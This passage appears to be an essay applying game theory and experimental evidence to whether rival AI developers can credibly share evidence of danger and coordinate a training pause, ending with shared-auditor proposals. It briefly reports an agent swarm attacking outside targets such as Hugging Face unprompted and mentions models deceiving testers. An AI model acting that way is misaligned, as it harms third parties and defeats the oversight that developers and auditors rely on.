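The theorem concerns a fact that stays the same, but developers replace their models every few months. Evidence about one model's aims may be of little use in judging its successor's, so developers partly have to start gathering evidence again. A and B would probably have to choose before they had commonly learned whether a particular new model was dangerous. They have a better chance with slower questions, such as whether a training method that all the laboratories use tends to produce deception, because evidence on that can build up over several generations of models.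 The developers would still have to agree on what the tests measure, and they can't settle that by each running more tests in private.

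## Why a rival's warning may not be believed

In the email game every message was true, so B never had to wonder whether A was lying. Real developers choose what their messages say. If A tells B that it has seen something dangerous and will slow down if B does, B has to consider whether A would have said the same thing if its tests had found nothing.

### What a developer that meant to race would say

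A gains from B's restraint whether or not A holds back too. At a danger of 15%, B's restraint is worth 2.20 to A if A holds back and 0.85 if A races. At 5%, where A races in any case, it is still worth 0.95. A developer that has found no evidence of danger and plans to race therefore has a reason to send the same warning as a worried one. The lie might work in two ways, by persuading B that A will hold back and that the technology is more dangerous than B had thought.

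Robert Aumann made the general argument in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness 2000) sets out his example, in which two players each choose between cooperating and playing safe. Each gets 9 if both cooperate and 7 if both play safe. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 8. A player who intends to play safe therefore gets 8 instead of 7 if the other cooperates, so even that player will promise to cooperate. Aumann concluded that an agreement to cooperate "conveys no information about what the players will do."

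Joseph Farrell, another economist, found this compelling if a player decides what to do before speaking, but much less clear if the player speaks first. People in Charness's experiment behaved differently in the two cases. Schlag and Vida (2015) model both, as talk about past actions and talk about future plans, and their predictions confirm the longstanding intuition about Aumann's game. A company that has bought the chips for its next training run and set a start date has nearly decided. Its promise to hold back should count for less than the same promise from a company still drawing up its budget.

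Farrell and Matthew Rabin suspected that talk would work in Aumann's game despite his argument. They call a message self-committing if the sender would want to act on it once the other player believed it. At a danger of 15%, A's promise to hold back passes this test, because if B believes it and holds back, A gets 0 by keeping its word and −0.50 by racing. At 5% the promise fails, since A would get 0.50 by racing against a rival that trusted it. B can't see whether A is in the 15% case or the 5% case.

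In the running example, a warning would be credible even if only a few of the developers that had found nothing refused to send a false one. A worried B thinks there is a 40% chance that A found nothing. If every developer that had found nothing sent a false warning, B would be only 60% confident after hearing one that A was worried, and B needs to be 63% confident. B would reach that level if just one in eight of these developers stayed silent rather than lie. If B had started with a 60% chance that A found nothing, about six in ten would have to be honest. Conscience and the fear of exposure probably stop some executives from inventing a safety incident. They do much less to prevent general expressions of concern, which a company can make without lying, whatever it plans to do.

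### When costless talk can avert an arms race

Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström found a partial way round Aumann's argument. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, each of two states privately knows how much it would give up by arming, in money and in everything else its leader values. Each wants the other to stay unarmed, as in Aumann's example. Without talk, every state arms, because a few would arm whatever happened and the rest fear facing one of them. But if both states first announce simultaneously that they are either a hawk or a dove, there is an equilibrium in which the announcements prevent most arms races, even though nothing holds the states to what they say.

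States with high costs of arming say "dove" and mean it. The most aggressive states also say "dove", because that gives them the best chance of facing an unarmed rival. The states in between say "hawk". They are fairly inclined to arm, but would not do so against a rival they knew to be unarmed. If both states say "dove", both stay unarmed unless one was lying. If one says "hawk" and the other says "dove", both arm. If both say "hawk", both stay unarmed, because a state bent on arming would have said "dove", and so each can infer that the other is not bent on arming.

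An in-between state that calls itself a hawk ends up in more arms races, but it always knows what its rival will do, and it values that knowledge more than other states do. Its candour also helps the sincere doves, because the states most easily frightened into arming no longer call themselves doves, so fear does not spread from the aggressive few to the rest.

The paper's equations show how much talk can achieve. Suppose that the cost of arming is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, that a state left unarmed against an armed rival loses 2, and that a state that alone is armed gains 0.008. Only 0.8% of states would arm against an unarmed rival, yet without talk every state arms. With talk, 83% are sincere doves, 10% are hawks and 7% are false doves, and both states stay unarmed about 70% of the time.

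The conditions are strict, and AI developers may well not meet them. States that would arm regardless have to be rare, and in this example the arrangement breaks down once they exceed about 3.7%. The equivalent in the running example is a developer that has found nothing, and each side puts the chance of facing one at 40%. The running example also has only worried and unworried developers, with no middle group to send the hawkish message, so an unworried developer copies whichever message makes its rival more likely to hold back. The states' private costs are assumed to be independent, but developers' evidence about a shared danger is correlated. Talk also achieves nothing in a prisoner's dilemma. Even when all the conditions hold, there is another equilibrium in which both sides ignore each other's messages.

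Baliga and Sjöström use British dealings with Germany to show how hard it is to recognise a rival that only pretends to want peace. In 1912 Winston Churchill proposed a year's pause in building battleships, apparently in earnest, and Germany refused. In 1935 Hitler signed a naval agreement that he did not intend to keep, and the British decided to risk trusting him. For AI developers, this implies that a rival determined to race would send the most conciliatory message. A rival that openly said it would race unless it saw others holding back might be easier to deal with.

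### Evidence that a rival can check

A could instead show B its evidence, such as records of its model deceiving testers, in enough detail for B's engineers to check. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each gave an argument which implies that developers would then reveal everything. In Milgrom's version, as summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018), the firm with the best news discloses it. Observers can then infer that a silent firm's news is not the best, so the firm with the second-best news discloses too, and so on until every firm has disclosed.

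A developer that wants its rival to hold back benefits most from alarming evidence. Suppose that tests can point to a danger of 30%, 15% or 5%. A developer with evidence for 30% publishes it, because its rival is then more likely to hold back. The rival of a developer that publishes nothing can therefore infer that it found 15% or 5%, so a developer at 15% publishes too, to avoid being mistaken for one at 5%. Only developers at 5% stay quiet, and their rivals can infer this from their silence. Since everyone can see what everyone else has published, the doubts about what each side knows would disappear as well.

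That argument holds only if the evidence is about a danger both developers share. If A reveals a fault found only in its own model, B may become more eager to race. Suppose A is racing and B puts the danger from its own AI at 5%. B gains 0.95 by joining the race if it thinks A's AI is equally safe, but 1.35 if it learns that the danger from A's AI is 15%.

A rival may also be silent because it has no evidence to share. One theory in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) is that managers can withhold information that would move their firm's share price without changing its future earnings, because investors can't tell whether they have any. A manager with bad news can then pass for one with no news. Similarly, an AI developer that withholds evidence of danger can pass for one that hasn't yet run the relevant tests.

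What a developer wants to hide depends on who is listening. It may want its rival to think it is worried, but it wants customers, investors and regulators to think its systems are safe. Suppose it cares only about these outsiders, that half of all developers have run a certain test, and that the test is equally likely to put the danger anywhere from 0% to 30%. If outsiders know all this, they will estimate the danger from a silent developer's AI at 17.6%. A developer will therefore publish a result below 17.6% and hide a higher one. If 90% of developers have run the test, silence looks worse, and developers hide only results above 22.8%.

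Outsiders therefore learn more if they know who has been testing. Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, shows that firms become willing to disclose worse news as investors become more likely to know whether a firm has any news. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023), in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, add that public information from other sources can lead a firm to disclose more. If each AI developer had to announce which misalignment tests it had run, but not the results, hiding a bad result would be harder.

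A developer that stays silent about danger also misleads its rivals. Suppose developers that find danger publish it only half the time. If A has found danger and hears nothing from B, A's estimate of the chance that B has found it too falls from 60% to 43%, below the 63% A needs to hold back. When both have found the same danger, they both publish only a quarter of the time, and they race the rest of the time.

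Whether A should publish depends on what it expects B to do. Publishing gains A 0.81 on average if it expects a worried B to publish too, because it can then turn a joint race into joint restraint whenever B is worried, but it gains A nothing if it expects a worried B to keep quiet. The decision to publish is therefore itself a stag hunt. Taking turns makes coordination easier, because once A has published, a worried B can gain 1.35 by publishing too, provided both then hold back.

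### What it costs to publish

These gains have to cover the costs of disclosure. In *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, Dye (1986) explains why managers who could prove everything they know may still disclose only part of it. He calls information proprietary if disclosing it could change the firm's future earnings, and evidence that a company's main product pursues its own aims surely qualifies.

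A company may keep a frightening test result private because of its investors. Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that global markets dipped on the first Monday after four leading companies endorsed a possible pause in September. At the time, many people expected Anthropic to seek $100 billion in a share offering that would value it at $2 trillion. A company planning such an offering has a lot to lose from disclosing a frightening result, even if its rivals would respond well to it.

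Disclosure can also bring in the government. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the Trump administration acted as a gatekeeper for the industry for the first time in response to an announcement by Anthropic on 7 April. The company said its unreleased model Claude Mythos had learned by itself to find and exploit security holes that nobody had noticed in common software for almost twenty years. That disclosure concerned a dangerous ability, not misalignment, but a developer with evidence of misalignment could reasonably expect similar attention.

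Sharing evidence may also reveal useful methods. To convince B's engineers that a training method produces deceptive models, A may have to describe the method, and B could then use it for other purposes. Companies already withhold some details for various reasons. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), for example, links to a risk report from August that Anthropic published only in redacted form.

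Antitrust law adds another risk, more for promising restraint than for sharing evidence. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed class of subscribers. The plaintiffs allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, and that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when Amodei's essay appeared and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with it.

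The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing to slow down, but not to a company deciding to do so by itself or to companies asking Congress for an exemption. A and B need such an agreement when the danger is 15%. The plaintiffs also treat a set of public statements as an agreement, although on Aumann's argument those statements gave no information about what any company would do. Even if the suit fails, it gives company lawyers a reason to advise saying less about future plans.

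Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had said at a recent hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to give the companies one.

### What company leaders made public in 2026

The year's public statements in favour of a slowdown began at Davos in January. According to a World Economic Forum transcript, Hassabis suggested that a slightly slower pace might be good but "would require some coordination." When the moderator told Amodei that he could just slow down, he answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an agreement for both sides to slow would be very hard to enforce. He was confident that he and Hassabis could work it out if they were the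 only competitors. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* reports that when somebody at another session asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, he said, "I think so."

Transformer describes the executives as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios used the same term in July. But a refusal to slow down unilaterally fits a stag hunt just as well. Hassabis's answer about a universal pause is what someone in a stag hunt would say, though someone in a prisoner's dilemma would also have reason to say it.

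In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms." He also wanted the laboratories to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved.

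Schulman's carefully worded claim is right, since all the signatories can see the same public list. But the common knowledge is limited to what they signed, which is that the world may need the option to buy time and that every company is under pressure not to slow down alone. Someone who put the danger at 3% could sign that as readily as someone who put it at 30%, and in the running example the person at 3% would race.

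Signing did not commit any signer's employer either, and the comments on the site are personal. Axios reports that Altman said OpenAI helped shape the statement's language. OpenAI's involvement makes the statement better evidence of what the company was willing to have people hear, but it also suggests that the statement required little that OpenAI would find burdensome.

Amodei's September essay was more specific. It gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face, without being asked to. Amodei wrote that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, and that every leading developer should act as if this one had happened to it.

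Anthropic committed unilaterally to only one of the essay's three steps, giving outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. The other two, which include limits on the rate of progress, require other companies and governments to take part. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI also said it would hold off on its share offering for the year while it continued its safety work. Both moves require OpenAI to give something up, so they are stronger evidence to a rival than a statement of concern, though neither is a promise to train more slowly.

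Many people distrusted the calls. Olson notes that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, and the investor Bill Gurley have repeatedly pointed out that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead. Another investor, Gavin Baker, thought Amodei was sincere but added that the proposals would be good for Amodei's business in the long run.

A company that would profit from a general slowdown has another motive for warning about danger, so its warnings are less convincing. But its claim that it would slow down if the others did is more convincing, because it would be better off in a joint slowdown even if it had exaggerated the danger. That claim may matter more than the warnings to a rival deciding whether to hold back. The argument works only for companies that are ahead, since one that is behind gains less from a freeze and more from catching up while the leaders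 wait.

By mid-September, the leaders had publicly stated their concern and their willingness to slow down if others did. They had not published all of their evidence, and had not yet discovered some of it. Anthropic, for example, did not learn of July's false police tip until late September, so no reader of Amodei's essay could have taken it into account. The companies' plans for their next models also remained largely private. Even if all four leaders were sincere, their statements showed only that each would hold back if the others did, which is also true of two developers who are both racing at a danger of 15%.

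## How people behave in these games in experiments

In theory, two developers whose private estimates of the danger are both close to 15% will race. Economists and psychologists have tested similar predictions by having students and online workers play games with the same structure. People generally take the risky cooperative action more often than the theory predicts, but they take it less often when they are unsure what the others know.

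### Cutoffs in the laboratory

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2002), in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, tested global games on groups of 15 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona. Each student chose between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action paid 20 points in one half of a session and 50 in the other, whatever the other students did. The risky action paid Y points if enough students chose it and nothing otherwise. Y ranged from 10 to 90, and fewer students were needed when it was higher. In most sessions, a Y of 40 required ten of the 15. All the students saw Y in 13 sessions, while in the other 12 each saw a private estimate within ten points of the true value. Students made 80 decisions in each half and earned about 14 to 22 euros.

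The risky action represents restraint here, and Y represents the danger, since a high Y makes cooperation more attractive. Almost all the students used a cutoff, playing safe below some value of Y and taking the risk above it. The table shows the average cutoff in the last four rounds of each half. A lower cutoff means more cooperation.

| Safe payoff and number who must join | Best cutoff for the group | Global-game prediction | Observed, private estimates | Observed, Y public |
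|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, more must join | 20 | 41.8 | 42.0 | 37.8 |
| 50, more must join | 50 | 66.0 | 57.0 | 52.6 |
| 20, fewer must join | 20 | 32.4 | 29.8 | 26.3 |
| 50, fewer must join | 50 | 61.0 | 55.2 | 53.0 |

(Each average in the last two rows comes from only two sessions.)

The theory predicted behaviour very well in the first row but badly in the second, where students with private estimates cooperated much more than predicted. Making Y public lowered the cutoffs, but only by two to five points. The published version, *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004), calls the differences in behaviour small. The students' behaviour did not show the sharp break that the theory predicts between public information and slightly inaccurate private information.

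For A and B, the best cutoff is 10% and the predicted one is 18%. If their cutoff moved the same fraction of the way from the best to the predicted figure as the students' did in the second row, they would hold back above about 13.5%, including at 15%. If it moved as far as in the first row, they would race at 15%. This is a crude way to apply a result from one game to another, but it shows that the evidence doesn't settle what happens in the middle of the range.

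Heinemann and colleagues suggest that the number of people who had to join may explain the difference. At the cutoff in the first row, the risky action succeeded only if at least ten of the 15 students chose it, compared with six in the second row. No group settled on a cutoff that needed more than 12. They also cite an experiment by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in which cooperation paid only if everyone took part. Groups of 14 to 16 always ended up choosing the safe action, whereas pairs managed to cooperate even when they kept changing partners. A pause between two developers therefore looks much easier than one that fails if any of a dozen stays out.

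When Y was public, the students behaved roughly as if each thought every other student had a two-in-three chance of taking the risk, which is more optimistic than the even odds behind the global-game prediction. Heinemann and colleagues fitted this figure to their results, so it still needs testing on new data. Developers with the same confidence in each other would hold back at any danger above 14.3%.

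Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter got results closer to the theory. According to Heinemann and colleagues, players in that experiment settled on the risk-dominant action whether the information was public or private. But the risk-dominant action also had the best worst-case payoff, so caution would explain the result just as well. The game also had only five possible states, which may have been too few to reveal small differences.

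Szkup and Trevino (2020) varied the accuracy of players' private signals and found the opposite of the predicted pattern. When signals were very accurate, players came close to the outcome that was best for them rather than the risk-dominant one. They were too optimistic about each other when signals were accurate and too pessimistic when signals were poor. If developers behave the same way, more accurate private tests would make restraint easier.

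### Private, shared and common knowledge

Psychologists have studied more directly how knowing what a partner knows affects what people do. In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014) paired people online as a butcher and a baker. Each could work alone for a small, certain profit. On days when conditions were good, they could earn more if the butcher made hot dogs and the baker made buns. The four experiments had 1,033 participants in total, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*.

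The researchers varied how the news of good conditions reached the players. Some players heard it from a messenger and had no idea whether their partner had heard (private knowledge). Others also knew that their partner had heard, and a third group knew, in addition, that their partner knew they had heard (both shared knowledge). The rest heard it from a loudspeaker that told everyone at once (common knowledge). According to Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), about 15% of people tried to cooperate with private knowledge, 50% with shared knowledge and 85% with common knowledge. The 15% figure hardly changed when the researchers varied the payoffs or the number of players. Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* gives slightly different figures of about 10% with private knowledge, just under half with either kind of shared knowledge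 and about 90% with common knowledge.

If a rival developer behaved like these players, only the loudspeaker would be enough at a danger of 15%, where restraint requires 63% confidence. At 30%, where it requires 26%, shared knowledge would also be enough. Private knowledge would not be enough at either level. The two games have different payoffs, so the percentages may not carry over, but the large gap between shared and common knowledge probably matters for AI too. Deutchman, Amir and colleagues (2022), in *Common knowledge promotes cooperation in the threshold public goods game*, report a similar benefit from common knowledge in a game where a group gains only if enough people contribute.

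A loudspeaker works well even though nobody can think through an endless list of beliefs about beliefs. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, argue that people take a shortcut. If they see that an event is public, they infer that any further statement of the form "she knows that he knows" must also be true. In their second study, 57 people watched cartoons of two security guards who both see a student spill coffee. The researchers then asked whether a sentence with 18 layers of knowledge, too many for anyone to follow, was justified. When the guards had seen the spill in full view of each other, 89.5% of participants said yes. When neither guard could see the other, 17.5% still said yes, although the correct answer was no.

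People mostly recognise common knowledge, but they sometimes see it where it doesn't exist. Training doesn't always prevent this mistake. De Freitas and colleagues say that while they were designing the study, two of the three of them credited a character with one layer of knowledge too many, until the third noticed.

### Trusting too few steps

That mistake can lead to large losses. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) uses a game much like the email game, with arrival times instead of messages. Two colleagues come to work by bus, ten minutes apart, and each knows only their own arrival time. If both arrive before 9:00, they want to meet in the canteen. Otherwise, both should go to their offices. The worst outcome is for one to go to the canteen and the other to the office.

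Someone who arrives at 8:50 has time for coffee, but their colleague may be coming at 9:00. Someone who arrives at 8:40 knows that both are in time, but a colleague who arrives at 8:50 may skip coffee in case the first person is coming at 9:00. The same reasoning applies to each earlier arrival, back to the first bus, so the only plan that never leaves anyone alone is to always go to the office.

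Almost no players chose the office every time. The 680 online workers each started with a $10 bonus and could lose up to $9.21 in a single round, depending on how sure they said they were. A pair that always chose the office with full confidence would have kept $9.80 each after ten rounds. The average player kept $2.36, and only 14% of pairs finished with any bonus left. About 90% of players went to the canteen when they arrived at 8:40, and about half did at 8:50. These proportions barely changed over the rounds, despite the losses. Players were asked afterwards from what time the canteen would be safe if they could agree on a time with their partner beforehand. Fewer than 4% answered that there was no such time.

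Going to the canteen at 8:20 was sensible because nearly everyone else would, though Bolander and colleagues treat it as a failure of reasoning. When both players arrived before 8:50, they met there more than 80% of the time. Most of the losses came near the boundary, where almost half the pairs went to different places if one player arrived at 8:50. By analogy, two developers with overwhelming evidence of danger might well both hold back, while if their evidence were borderline, often only one would.

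Whether one developer holding back alone is worse than both racing depends on the payoffs. In the canteen game, splitting up is far worse than both going to their separate offices. In the running example at a danger of 15%, a developer that holds back alone ends up 0.85 worse off than if both had raced, but its rival ends up 0.85 better off, so their combined payoff is the same. The loss might still make that developer less willing to try again, as the online workers became slightly less willing to go to the canteen after a split.

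People who played the email game in an experiment learned to distrust each other. *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (Strzalecki, 2014) describes the experiment, in which Colin Camerer capped the number of messages and had players change partners each time. At first very few players refused to take the risky action, and none refused after seeing six or more messages. As they kept playing, the number of messages they wanted before taking the risky action rose until it exceeded the maximum the game allowed. By then coordination had become impossible, as Rubinstein's argument predicts.

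### Why reasoning less can mean cooperating more

Strzalecki offers an explanation for the early rounds. In his model, each player can take a limited number of reasoning steps and believes that the others can take fewer. The simplest players attack regardless of what messages they have received. Players who can take one step see that attacking is a mistake if they have heard nothing. Those who can take two may see that attacking is also a mistake if their partner may have heard nothing, and so on. But a player who can take only ten steps eventually has no reason left to hold back, and attacks after six messages at the latest.

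That alone would still leave very clever players demanding very many messages. Strzalecki proves a stronger result. If clever players think it likely enough that their partners are a good deal less clever, there is some number of messages after which everyone can attack, however many steps they can take. This remains true if some players reason perfectly, provided they make up less than a third of the total. (If the simplest players never attack, nobody else need attack either.)

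The same idea helps A and B when the danger is 15%. Suppose some developers are trusting, meaning that a trusting B would hold back after receiving the warning and a trusting A would hold back after receiving one confirmation. A careful A that has received one confirmation and replied to it doesn't know whether the reply arrived. If it didn't, a careful B would race, but a trusting B would still hold back. So even a careful A reaches the 63% confidence it needs that B will hold back if it thinks there is at least about a 26% chance that B is trusting.

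Dulleck (2002), in *The E-Mail Game Revisited*, gets a similar result from poor memory. The unravelling that leads both players to race requires them to keep an exact count of messages, and Dulleck lets one of them lose track for a while. Suppose A and B both plan to hold back after ten messages, but A can't tell whether its computer has sent ten or eleven. The exchange could then have stopped at any of four almost equally likely points, and B has sent too few messages to hold back at only one of them. A is therefore about 75% confident that B will hold back, so A does too. B knows that A confuses the two numbers, so it can also hold back.

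Dulleck also considers players who count messages in different units, for example by noting only every fourth one. These players can generally coordinate too, unless both use the same units and their counts overlap in the wrong way. A chief executive who remembers only that the two companies have "been over this several times" may be better able to cooperate than one with a complete log.

Limited reasoning matters in the global game too. Heinemann and colleagues cite experiments in which people failed to reason more than three levels deep about one another's beliefs. If the developers' tests are accurate to within one percentage point, three rounds of elimination rule out restraint only up to a danger of about 12.5%, so two developers who both measure 15% can still expect restraint from each other. With tests accurate to a tenth of a point, three rounds rule it out up to 10.6% at most. This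 may partly explain why accurate signals helped the players in Szkup and Trevino's experiment. But limited reasoning cannot fully explain what people do, because a player who simply assumes even odds reaches the global-game cutoff without deep reasoning, and students in the first row of the table ended up there.

### From students to AI companies

AI developers would get very little practice, because a board gets only one chance to decide on a pause. That favours cooperation if they behave like Camerer's players, who grew suspicious only with repetition, and Strzalecki thinks limited reasoning matters most in games that are new to the players. But people also make more plain mistakes at first. In Heinemann and colleagues' experiment, fewer than 11 of the 15 students on average used a sensible cutoff in the first round, compared with nearly 13 in the second, after they had seen some results.

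Practice at cooperating can help, though. Students who started with a safe payoff of 50, where cooperation came more easily, later used cutoffs about five points lower at a safe payoff of 20 than students who started at 20. Two companies that had already kept a small agreement might likewise find a larger one easier.

Companies can also hire advisers who know the theory. In the canteen game, 80 students on a university course about artificial intelligence and multi-agent systems lost an average of $0.83 a round, against $1.59 for the online workers, though the comparison is loose because the students knew their winnings were imaginary. But expert advice could do harm in an AI race. If A thinks that B's board has also heard from a game theorist, A will put the chance that B is trusting below 26%, and the chain of doubt will return. The advisers would do better to tell both boards to settle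 on one warning and one reply.

The stakes also differ, and it is hard to tell in which direction this biases the results. Nobody in these experiments could lose more than a few dollars of winnings, so the results are little evidence of how a company would behave if it might lose its lead for good. In the hot-dog, canteen and currency games, a player who plays safe also gains nothing from the other's cooperation, so these players lacked a racing developer's motive to mislead.

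Charness's experiment does include such a motive, because it used the payoffs from Aumann's example. Aumann had argued that a promise to cooperate would give the other player no information. Charness found that messages usually led both players to cooperate when the sender had not yet chosen, but worked much less well when the sender had already chosen. People seem to be more honest, or at least more consistent, than Aumann assumed. But the temptation in that game was small, 8 points instead of 7, and the players had no private information about whether cooperation was worthwhile. A developer that has found no danger has a stronger reason to lie than those players did.

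The players in all these experiments were individuals, but a company's decision usually needs several people's consent. Suppose five executives decide whether B holds back, and each independently has an 85% chance of supporting restraint, the rate at which people cooperated after the loudspeaker announcement. If all five must agree, B holds back only 44% of the time, too rarely for A to do the same at a danger of 15%. If a majority is enough, B holds back 97% of the time. Executives who talk to one another won't decide independently, so the gap between the two rules would be smaller, but A would still need to know who at B can veto a pause.

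## Public verification of the danger

A developer that hears of a danger from its rival can't be sure that the rival is telling the truth or that its own reply got through. A third party that tested the systems itself and told both developers the result could remove both doubts. In Rubinstein's version of the email game, one player learns the true state and informs the other. In 2003 the economist Nicola Dimitri added a similar third party to the game, a mediator who informs both players without either having to reply.

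Suppose an auditor finds that the danger is 15% rather than 5%, and sends A and B the same notice. Each notice independently has a 1% chance of getting lost. If A receives its notice, it is 99% sure that B has one too, far above the 63% it needs to hold back, and B can reason the same way. Both hold back 98% of the time. They do so without exact common knowledge of the danger, since neither is certain that the other has heard. Common q-belief with a q of 99% is enough. In this example, mutual restraint would survive any loss rate up to 37%.

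A single warning from A to B, with no reply, did slightly better in the email game, at 99%, but A's computer couldn't send a false warning there. The mediator's advantage is that B doesn't have to trust a competitor that gains from B's restraint.

The arrangement also depends on each developer knowing that the auditor tells both. If A thinks there is a 60% chance that the auditor also briefs B, A can be at most 59% confident that B will hold back, so it races. An auditor that gave every company the same confidential briefing, without mentioning that the others received it, could leave them all in this position.

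### How accurate the public evidence must be

Dimitri's mediator knows the true state, but a real auditor would have an estimate with some error. A and B would also still have their own test results, so the chain of slightly lower estimates from the global game would return. Morris and Shin worked out how accurate a public estimate must be to break that chain.

In their game, joining a risky project is worth θ to a player if the other joins too, and θ − 1 if not. Staying out is worth 0. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria when θ is known to be between 0 and 1. Now suppose nobody knows θ, but both players see a public estimate whose error has a standard deviation (roughly, its typical size) of τ. Each also has a private estimate with an error of typical size σ. All the errors follow the normal bell curve. The players then have only one equilibrium, whatever the public estimate, if

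(σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π.

When the left side exceeds 2π (about 6.28), some values of the public estimate allow several equilibria. With a private error of 0.05 and a public error of 0.15, the left side is 2.6, so there is only one equilibrium. Reducing the public error to 0.10 raises the left side to 13.9, and a public estimate in the middle of the range then leaves both outcomes possible.

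The same method works with A and B's payoffs, but the boundary is in a different place because the confidence they need doesn't fall in a straight line as the danger rises. Suppose a public test puts the danger at 15%, with a typical error of 1.5 percentage points, and each developer combines this with its own tests, which have a typical error of one point. A developer whose combined estimate is only 12% must have had a low result from its own tests, and it expects its rival's result to have been closer to the public one. It is therefore 85% sure that its rival's combined estimate is higher than its own, compared with 50% without the public result. That is enough for it to hold back, which requires 81%. The chain of doubt that starts at 10% now ends at about 10.6%, and two developers whose estimates are 15% can both hold back.

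If the private tests' typical error shrinks to a quarter of a point while the public test stays the same, the 85% falls to 59%. Each developer now relies mostly on its own result and expects its rival to do the same. Restraint at 15% becomes impossible again. The table shows how large the public test's typical error can be before this happens.

| Typical error of private tests | Largest public error, public result 15% | Largest public error, public result 12% |
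|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.6 points | 0.9 points |
| 0.5 points | 1.1 points | 0.6 points |
| 0.25 points | 0.8 points | 0.4 points |

The public test can be less accurate than the private ones, but it has to improve as they do. When private errors shrink to a quarter of their size, public errors must shrink to about half of theirs. Better testing inside the companies could therefore undo what outside verification had achieved if the public test doesn't improve enough.

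A vague public result can be worse than none. Suppose A and B each privately measure a danger of 20%, with a typical error of half a percentage point. That is above the global-game cutoff of about 18%, so both can hold back. Then a public test with a typical error of two points gives 15%. A's estimate barely changes, dropping to 19.7%, but A now suspects that B is less worried. A puts the chance that B's estimate is higher than its own at 34%, and a developer at the cutoff would need that chance to be 45% to hold back. The same problem arises at every other cutoff short of near-certain catastrophe, so both race. The effect is weaker if a second racer adds to the danger. Morris and Shin make the general point that public information can still strongly influence what players do even when it barely changes what they believe about the facts.

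Nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe to within a percentage point, so these figures are useful mainly for showing the direction of the effects. Morris and colleagues list a related criticism of global games, that arguments about the relative accuracy of public and private signals are hard to settle when nobody can say what those signals are in real life.

### From a public finding to a joint pause

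Even a perfectly accurate result of 15%, announced in front of everyone, would make restraint possible but not guarantee it. The 63% confidence has to come from something else, most obviously an agreement about what each party will do when such a finding appears.

Suppose that agreement has A and B each promise to hold back if the other does. They then keep their promises whether both hold back or both race. If each instead promises to hold back when the auditor reports a danger of 15% or more, then after such a report they can keep their promises only by holding back.

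The trigger also has to leave little room for interpretation. Suppose the agreement refers to "serious" evidence, and each board independently has a 60% chance of judging a finding serious. A board that judges it serious can be only 60% confident that the other board agrees, so it races. The auditor could avoid this by publicly declaring whether a finding meets the standard.

Verification therefore has to satisfy five requirements:

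- Both developers find the result credible. If the auditor also raises the alarm in one out of five cases where the danger is only 5%, an alarm implies an average danger of 12.7% in the running example, and the required confidence rises from 63% to 76%.
- The result reaches the people at both companies who can stop a training run.
- Each developer knows that the other has seen the result and believes it.
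- The result is precise enough, compared with what each developer knows privately, to bring their views of each other together.
- Both have agreed beforehand what they will do about it.

### An auditor for everyone

The proposal closest to Dimitri's mediator is *Coordinated pausing* (2023), which Alaga and Schuett wrote at the Centre for the Governance of AI. They suggested that developers stop training and releasing a model when it fails tests for dangerous abilities, and that other developers then pause work on similar models. They considered four ways to arrange this: public pressure, a contract between the developers, a single auditor hired by all the developers, and a law requiring the tests and the pause.

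Alaga and Schuett thought the shared auditor particularly promising. Each developer would authorise it to test all its frontier models and to tell the other developers if one failed. Each would also commit in advance to pause if the auditor reported a failure, even in another company's model, and to resume only with the auditor's permission. This arrangement satisfies the requirements about reaching both sides and supplies an agreed response. An intermediary might also avoid some of the antitrust problems that a direct agreement between rivals could raise, though Alaga and Schuett offer no legal opinion.

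Alaga and Schuett leave open the danger threshold that would trigger the scheme, which they call one of its most important and most difficult parts. They also leave open which models count as similar. This matters because, as we saw earlier, a fault found only in A's model gives B more reason to race, so the auditor would have to say whether the fault comes from methods that B also uses. Alaga and Schuett designed the scheme around dangerous abilities, but they note that tests for misalignment could trigger it too.

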